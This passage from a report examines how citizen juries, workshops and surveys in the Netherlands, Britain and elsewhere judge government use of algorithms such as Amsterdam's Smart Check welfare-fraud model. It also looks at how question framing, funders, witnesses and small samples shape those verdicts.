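In May 2026, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism reached a conclusion similar to the council's and called for an end to current uses of data-driven profiling. The national government had created this expert advisory panel partly in response to the benefits scandal. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the work, told the University of Amsterdam that nobody had convincingly shown such profiling to be effective. He suggested checking people at random, or everyone where possible, and said research had found random checks at least as effective. He had also warned that Smart Check's training data could carry over the biases of past investigations.

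Unlike the Participation Council, the commission set conditions under which the government could resume profiling. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The government would first have to show that profiling works and does not discriminate.

Parliament has not supported a halt. In *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), the MP Beckerman asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations, but only six parties voted for the motion on 16 June, according to the lower house's voting record, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The same day, the house voted to encourage as many public bodies as possible to use a discrimination test, but rejected a motion to make one compulsory across the public sector.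 The standards body NEN has since published a practical guideline for public bodies that use profiling algorithms (TNO, *Fair profiling with algorithms*, 2026).

In July, the interior minister told the upper house that the cabinet would respond to the profiling report together with the commission's final report (Heerma, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The response was still pending in mid-October, when the ministry discussed its timing in a progress letter (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

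### Do people want to ban police technology?

Police tools also look for wrongdoing, so they are a natural comparison. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, ran the largest British deliberation on facial recognition, the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Biometric technologies identify or categorise people by features such as their face, voice or fingerprints. Fifty members of the public from the Bristol and Manchester areas took part in about 60 hours of workshops. They heard from the police, regulators, developers and campaigners, and discussed what is acceptable in the use of biometrics. The institute also held separate workshops with people whom the technology might treat unfairly, including disabled people and people from ethnic minorities.

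The members made 30 recommendations. They wanted stronger laws, an independent body with real authority to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use. These are mostly conditions for using biometrics. The question covered unlocking a phone as well as police cameras, so a total ban would have been a strange answer. The recommendations are better evidence of how people want governments to regulate biometrics than of whether they would accept a particular police camera.

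People came closest to supporting a ban when they discussed the police scanning faces in public. The RSA's jurors distrusted the police who would use the technology, and several young people in its workshops would accept it only if it was perfect, which would in practice ban it.

Predictive tools met less resistance than facial recognition. Participants in the 2021 transparency dialogue were fairly relaxed about software that plans patrols, and some of the RSA's jurors supported HART. However, one participant in New Zealand wanted the parole score removed. A jury drawn from the general public may have found HART easier to accept because it affected only people the police had already arrested, while facial recognition affects everyone who walks past a camera.

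### Three explanations

The first possible explanation for the Amsterdam verdict is that the council spoke for the people Smart Check would score. Those people would suffer the consequences of any mistake, and they knew the welfare office well. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, reviews a handful of studies in which benefit recipients deeply distrusted predictive analytics and further automation. Recipients said that officials had handled their data carelessly and repeatedly asked for the same information. They distrusted automated support as well as fraud checks.

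The Participation Council also judged one real system, which may matter. A group discussing facial recognition in general can imagine a good version and attach conditions to it, but the council knew which variables the city planned to use and which welfare office would act on the scores. As an adviser, it was also free to say no, which is harder for a group that is asked what conditions should apply.

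A third explanation is that Smart Check looked for wrongdoing. When an algorithm that looks for people in need makes an error, someone usually misses out on help, but someone whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could have investigators at their door. Kersing quotes a benefit recipient, Mrs. Ceylan, who told a Rotterdam committee in 2021 that physical and digital checks "just need to stop". She objected to officials searching her laundry basket as well as to what they might do with her data, so replacing the algorithm with a person would not have satisfied her.

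All three explanations fit the Participation Council. Other cases have some of the same features:

| Case | Did it ask the people affected? | Was it about one real system? | Did the system look for wrongdoing? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council on Smart Check | Yes, along with advocates | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| RSA youth workshops on facial recognition | Yes, people more likely to be stopped | No | Yes | Several said no unless it was perfect |
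| RSA jury on HART | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, the risk of reoffending | Mixed |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | Partly | No | Some uses | Regulate |
| Transparency dialogue on parking | Yes, for anyone who drives | No | Yes | High trust |
| Social care users on Magic Notes | Yes | Yes | No | 75% positive |

The last row suggests that the first two explanations are incomplete. Social care users were judging Magic Notes, a real tool that would be used on them, and most liked it. But Magic Notes writes up meetings and doesn't score anyone, so it differs from Smart Check in more than its purpose.

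The parking case counts against the third explanation, that people object to systems that look for wrongdoing. A camera that catches drivers without a permit does exactly that, yet participants in the dialogue trusted it most. The penalty is small, and the camera records something the driver has done. Smart Check flagged possible problems based on an applicant's resemblance to earlier cases. People may object more to being suspected because of what others did than to a search for wrongdoing.

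The RSA jury's response to HART gives the first explanation some support, because HART was a real system that estimated the risk of crime, and a jury of mostly unaffected people did not reject it. But HART could also get someone into a rehabilitation programme and spare them a conviction. Smart Check offered applicants no comparable benefit, only a lower chance of a needless investigation if it worked. There was only one formal rejection, and the cases differed in many other ways, so the evidence can't show which feature mattered most.

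A better test would change one feature at a time. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amsterdam could propose that algorithm to the same kind of council, as a real project with similar data. If members accepted it, the search for wrongdoing would look like the main reason they rejected Smart Check. If they rejected it too, distrust of the welfare office or concern about personal data would be a more likely reason.

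A second comparison is with the random checks proposed by the State Commission, which also look for wrongdoing but don't score anyone. If a council rejected Smart Check but accepted random checks, its objection would be to profiling. A council that shared Mrs. Ceylan's view would reject both. The city could also present Smart Check, with the same documents, to a random sample of residents to find out how much the result depends on who is asked.

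The city can no longer ask the original council, which its executive proposed abolishing in December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024). A newer advisory council has up to 12 seats, at least six of them for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025). The city could put all three proposals to that council and to the random sample of residents.

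## How far can these verdicts be trusted?

Lay deliberators in several countries have reached similar conclusions about human involvement, safeguards and the difference between policing and medicine. This may be because informed people tend to agree about these things, but the organisers also asked similar questions, showed people similar material and wrote up the results in similar ways, which could explain part of the pattern. Surveys help to tell these explanations apart, because respondents have usually not met a witness or a facilitator.

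### Questions that lean towards yes

In its question, the RSA all but asked its jurors to name conditions. People can usually think of some whether or not they like the technology, and a jury that rejected it on the first morning would have had little left to discuss for the rest of its four days.

The 2019 juries in Manchester and Coventry had even less opportunity to reject automation. They chose between three automated systems, so a juror who would rather have left the decision to a doctor or a police officer couldn't vote for that. The results show which system jurors preferred, but they don't show whether jurors wanted an automated system at all.

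The way researchers frame a discussion can also shape what they find. CDEI's *AI Governance* (2022) describes focus groups in which 41 people discussed uses of AI such as screening job applicants and detecting tax fraud. The researchers organised the discussions around three principles that the government's Office for AI had already defined: transparency, fairness and accountability. They concluded that people want all three, as well as privacy. Participants may well value all four, but the researchers had started with three of them.

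Deliberators sometimes challenge the question they are asked. Māori specialists in New Zealand objected to being asked how to increase their trust, and some Cambridgeshire residents questioned whether councils needed AI at all. But a verdict that lists conditions doesn't show how many people would have preferred to say no. None of the main projects tested this, which organisers could do by giving two similar juries the same witnesses, then asking one whether the police should use a tool and the other under what conditions.

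### Who paid for the deliberations

Google's AI company DeepMind funded the RSA's jury. The RSA describes DeepMind as the jury's commissioner but says the company played no part in designing or running it. The RSA also says that it kept editorial control and that DeepMind could comment only on the same basis as everyone else. An advisory group assessed the jury's materials. Its members included academics, people from Accenture and Samsung, and an associate of Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation.

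These are real safeguards, although the RSA chose the advisory group itself. The jury also reached conclusions that an AI company seems unlikely to pay for. Jurors wanted a legal right to an explanation, independent audits and policies to protect people from unemployment. DeepMind's money, if it had any effect, more likely influenced which subjects came up. The three case studies covered recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice, not the companies that build these systems, although the jurors' list of questions for institutions included "Who is profiting?"

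Public bodies have interests too. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) traces the regulator's work on explanations to a 2017 review of the AI industry, which recommended it to support the uptake of AI. The ICO co-commissioned the 2019 juries and had a say in the scenarios, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper by van der Veer and colleagues. It needed guidance that organisations could follow, so it had more use for a verdict on when to explain decisions than for one on whether to automate them. To its credit, it also published a list of the research's weaknesses, including doubts about its own wording.

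A sponsor can't count on a favorable verdict. In Amsterdam, city officials briefed the Participation Council on a system they had built and wanted to use, and the council advised them to stop.

### What witnesses can do to a verdict

Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, give the clearest example of a witness influencing a jury. In summer 2019, they asked 12 people to spend a day working out what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Two of the researchers were the expert witnesses and the third was the facilitator. Before hearing from either expert, the jurors drew up 11 criteria, which included transparency, the ability to opt out and legal sanctions but not human oversight.

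Kennedy then gave a 20-minute talk on five benefits and five risks. The last risk was that people defer to computers because computers seem objective, and it took up most of the question session. Afterwards, the jurors added six criteria, four of which related directly to that risk. One was that a system should always have human oversight. None of the six made the jury's top five that morning, but a demand for "human fail-safes" was among the five it agreed on at the end of the day.

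This matters because human involvement is the most common condition across all the deliberations. If one item in a short talk can put it on the list, other juries may also have picked it up from their witnesses, including the RSA's jury, which heard from 24.

However, people also want human involvement when no witness has suggested it. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes an online experiment in which one group considered EU politicians deciding alone, another an automated system deciding alone, and a third politicians passing decisions that a system had suggested. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, participants in Germany consistently regarded fully automated decisions as illegitimate, and thought AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them.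 Witnesses therefore probably don't create the demand for human involvement, though they may strengthen it.

The choice of witnesses is a bigger problem for comparisons between services. In 2019, only the medical scenarios had witnesses who spoke for the people affected, and van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have influenced how jurors weighed accuracy against explanations. The subject and the type of witness changed together, so the votes alone can't show how much each mattered.

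### Invented systems and the people who check them

The 2019 jurors had to assume that System C was right 95 percent of the time. With a real system, accuracy is one of the first things people doubt, as some of the RSA's jurors did with HART, so using an invented system can remove a common reason for rejecting it. It can also add reasons, as when people in New Zealand filled the deliberate gaps in the stories with their own worries.

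People deliberating about a real project can raise problems that organisers would not think to write into a scenario about a made-up council, as Cambridgeshire residents did with the backlog of housing repairs.

Many organisers ask outsiders to check their materials. The 2019 panel reviewed everything from the scenarios to the questionnaires, but its task was to look for bias towards accuracy or towards explanations. A programme could be fair to both and still make automation look inevitable, and the panel would have had no reason to object. HeRC's *Health Data on Trial* (2016), about two earlier juries on patient records, sets aside a page for reports of bias, which is an easy way to let readers see any complaints.

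### Who writes down what the jury thinks

The RSA's own staff helped run the small-group discussions, after training in staying neutral while guiding jurors towards decisions. They also wrote the summaries that jurors checked at the next session. But the last two sessions were more than four months apart, and after that long it is hard to remember what a summary has left out. The RSA acknowledges its team's role in shaping the material and suggests future juries could keep their own records.

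Kennedy and colleagues noticed the same thing on a smaller scale. Jurors often made a long statement or thought out loud, and the facilitator summarized this in a phrase for the list. She tried not to add anything, but the wording was often hers.

Van der Veer and colleagues did more than most to avoid this, but they didn't completely separate running the juries from analysing the jurors' reasons. Niels Peek, whom the paper lists among the people who designed and ran the juries, also discussed and refined the final themes with the lead analyst. Malcolm Oswald, from the company that ran the juries, analysed the votes, but counting the votes of 36 jurors leaves little room for judgement.

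The jurors in Manchester and Coventry also wrote reports in their own words. According to van der Veer and colleagues, these reports strongly matched the researchers' themes, although nobody asked the jurors to confirm the match. Readers can compare the two accounts, which they can't do when only the organiser's version exists.

### What can 36 votes show?

If the 36 jurors were a random sample of the public, their votes would give a range for the share of the public who would choose the same system after the same process. The method used to calculate a 95 percent range captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. The ranges below use Wilson's formula, which works well for small groups.

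| Vote in 2019 | Jurors out of 36 | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (System C), kidney matching | 33 | 92% | 78–97% |
| No explanation (System C), criminal justice | 8 | 22% | 12–38% |
| Full explanation (System A), criminal justice | 15 | 42% | 27–58% |
| Partial explanation (System B), criminal justice | 13 | 36% | 22–52% |

The first two ranges are so far apart that, even with so few jurors, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between kidney matching and criminal justice. The last two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the votes can't show whether the public would prefer a full or a partial explanation from the police. If one juror had switched from System A to System B, the two would have tied.

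Even these ranges are too narrow, because the jurors were not a random sample. Of the 36 jurors, 32 came through a job website, although the Jefferson Center, whose staff ran the sessions, lists the recruitment method as "random selection". Matching the jurors to the census corrects for things like age and gender but not for whatever leads someone to apply for five days of paid discussion.

The matching was also imperfect. Only 61 percent of the jurors had jobs, compared with 76 percent of working-age people in the UK, and 58 percent had at least two A levels or a degree, compared with 43 percent in England. People who use a job website may also have been rejected for jobs recently, which could have affected their verdicts in the hiring scenario. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), a survey of people in and around Pittsburgh, had 1,566 respondents but gives no margin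 of error, because they had volunteered for a research registry and margins of error apply only to random samples.

The jurors had also spent days talking to each other. The ranges are calculated as if every vote were independent, but one persuasive person could have moved several votes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike people in the same group are. *ρ* is 0 if they are no more alike than people in different groups and 1 if they are identical.

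With juries of 18 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 2.7, so 36 jurors would provide about as much information as 13 independent respondents. The range would widen to about 66–98 percent for the kidney vote and about 20–67 percent for System A in criminal justice. The kidney vote would still indicate a majority, but we could conclude almost nothing about System A.

The real value of *ρ* is unknown, but the hiring vote suggests that it was above zero. Fourteen of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, compared with six of the 18 in Manchester. If the 36 votes were randomly split into two groups of 18, a gap at least that wide would appear less than 2 percent of the time. Chance could still explain the gap, because it is the most striking of those in the four scenarios, but it is what one would expect if discussion had moved each jury towards a shared view.

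The organisers could see this gap only because they ran the jury twice. Repeating a jury is one of the best safeguards against reading too much into one group. The University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing* reports that 87 to 100 percent of jurors supported each of the three pandemic data programmes, across three juries in 2021. That support clearly didn't depend on one unusual group. But if a second jury hears the same witnesses, any bias in their evidence will affect both juries, and organisers would have to change the witnesses to test for it.

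### Are the British typical?

Five of the 11 main cases are British, and the rest come from other wealthy democracies. The British cases include the only large set of anonymous votes on explanations and the most detailed work on notices and registers.

The studies also build on one another. The organisers of the 2019 juries used the RSA's survey to choose jurors with a typical range of views, and Woodruff and colleagues based their workshops partly on those juries. The workshops could have inherited any flaw in the juries' design, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects. But Woodruff and colleagues held four of their five workshops outside Britain, where participants also wanted explanations and a human to talk to.

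For a broader comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey experiment from December 2025. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or technology firms in charge, and set national or international rules. The study is about who should regulate AI, not about automated decisions by government, but it covers some of the same concerns.

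Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was especially strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically clear in China. British deliberators may therefore ask for more safeguards than people in some other countries would.

Distrust of companies also varies by country. People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government regulation to self-regulation by technology firms. People in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to companies where the state is less able to regulate complicated technology. A jury in São Paulo might have been much less worried about Palantir than the Sussex jury was.

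### What people say without deliberating

In a YouGov survey for the RSA in April 2018, a month before the jury first met, 60 percent of respondents opposed or strongly opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and in criminal justice. The jury was more accepting, with some support for HART and for software that helps decide on pay rises.

The jury's greater acceptance of these systems may not have come only from learning about them. The RSA had balanced its jury between positive, neutral and negative attitudes to technology. If 60 percent of the public opposed these uses, a jury in which only a third started out negative would probably have been more accepting even if nobody had changed their mind. It is hard to say how much of the difference this explains, because a person can like technology and still oppose its use by the police. Jurors and poll respondents were also asked different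 questions. Respondents asked "Do you support this?" could not answer "yes, if an officer decides".

The Allegheny County survey took place in April and May 2021. It gives some independent support for the idea that the answer depends on the service:

| Public service | Approve of government using algorithms |
|---|---|
| Transportation | 71% |
| Public health | 55% |
| Social services | 37% |
| Criminal justice | 37% |

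In the survey, nobody had chosen sympathetic witnesses for one service and not another, yet health still did better than criminal justice, by 18 percentage points. In the 2019 juries, the share of jurors willing to do without explanations was about 70 points higher for kidney matching than for criminal justice. The two figures measure different things, but the survey suggests that the juries were right about which service did better and may have exaggerated the gap.

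The respondents' main worries were also familiar. Seventy-three percent were concerned that little is known about how algorithms work. Sixty-five percent were concerned about the lack of public involvement, and the same share about outsiders getting access to the data. Non-White respondents were two to three times as likely as White respondents to strongly disagree with using algorithms across the services. This fits the strong objections in the RSA's workshops with young people from ethnic minorities.

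The wording of a survey can also affect its results. Only 8 percent of the Allegheny respondents said they knew of any algorithm their local government used. When they saw a list of examples, about two-thirds had heard of at least one, most often the smart traffic lights. If a poll uses only the word "algorithms", its results may reflect what respondents think the word means.

*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) avoided this by describing particular systems to people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden. The survey, conducted in late 2021, had 4,501 respondents, though only 15 to 17 percent of those invited took part. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements about each system, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4, where a higher score means a more positive view and 2.5 is the midpoint.

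| System | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts unemployed people into groups for training and support | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicts which children are at risk of harm at home | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Uses facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

These results don't fit the deliberations well. The RSA's jurors and the young people in its workshops were most hostile to facial recognition, but people in all three countries rated it above a system that helps the unemployed. They did so even though the description of facial recognition included a fairly high rate of false matches.

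One reason may be that the scores cover whether a system is efficient, objective and fair. A person can agree that facial recognition is efficient without wanting it on their street. Most respondents also had little reason to expect the police to stop them. In Germany and Sweden, people with more education were more positive about the police system, and Kaun and colleagues speculate that they don't see themselves as at risk. The RSA's workshops, by contrast, deliberately sought out people who saw themselves as at risk. How hostile a group is to police technology probably depends a lot on who takes part.

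Kaun and colleagues also found that people who trusted institutions such as the police and the courts tended to be *more* negative about the systems. Deliberators in Britain and New Zealand, by contrast, often objected to an algorithm because they distrusted the body that would use it. The survey result is hard to interpret because the analysis also adjusted for how suitable people thought automation was for government in general. If trust makes people think automation is suitable, that adjustment would remove much of trust's positive effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trusted agency will find it easy to automate.

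### Did deliberating change anyone's mind?

A few projects give some idea of how participants' views change during these exercises. In the BritainThinks dialogue, trust rose for some people and fell for others. Most participants in NHS England's 2024 deliberation became more willing to share health data, though the deliberation was not about automated decisions. CDEI says that most participants thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks by the end of its 2022 focus groups, but it doesn't say how many thought so at the start.

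Kennedy and colleagues came closer by asking jurors to record their feelings on sticky notes throughout the day. The jurors began with a mixture of support, anxiety and doubt. After they had talked among themselves for an hour, nobody felt more positive, and those with strong negative feelings felt worse. After Kennedy's balanced talk, most were ambivalent. By the end, some wrote that they would trust data-driven systems if organisations met the jury's criteria. Discussion made the jurors more critical at first, and they became more accepting only after hearing from an expert and writing some rules. With 12 people and no comparison group, we can't know whether Kennedy's talk, the rules or the passing of time made the difference.

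The same researchers had also surveyed the British public about ways of managing personal data. The usual arrangement, in which people accept a company's terms of service, was by far the least popular in the survey, but the jury ranked it third out of five. Jurors had asked how the alternatives would work and what they would cost, and began to doubt that anyone could introduce them. Deliberators may sometimes accept an existing system because they have learned how hard it would be to replace, not because they think it is good.

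Information alone probably has less effect than deliberation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI did little to change people's trust in government projects or their support for them. Existing privacy concerns and trust in government were better predictors of both. If deliberation does change minds, it may be because people can ask questions and argue, rather than because they have read about safeguards.

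The 2019 juries came close to a proper test. Beforehand, the organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. Of the 36 people they chose, 23 (64 percent) were not comfortable, the same share as in the RSA's poll. Only three jurors voted against System C in the kidney scenario, so at least 20 of those 23 must have voted for it. But every option on the ballot was automated, so their votes don't show that they had become comfortable with automation.

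Van der Veer and colleagues don't report asking the question again at the end. Repeating it would have taken a few minutes. The organisers could also have asked the more than 400 people who applied but didn't get a place again, as a comparison group.
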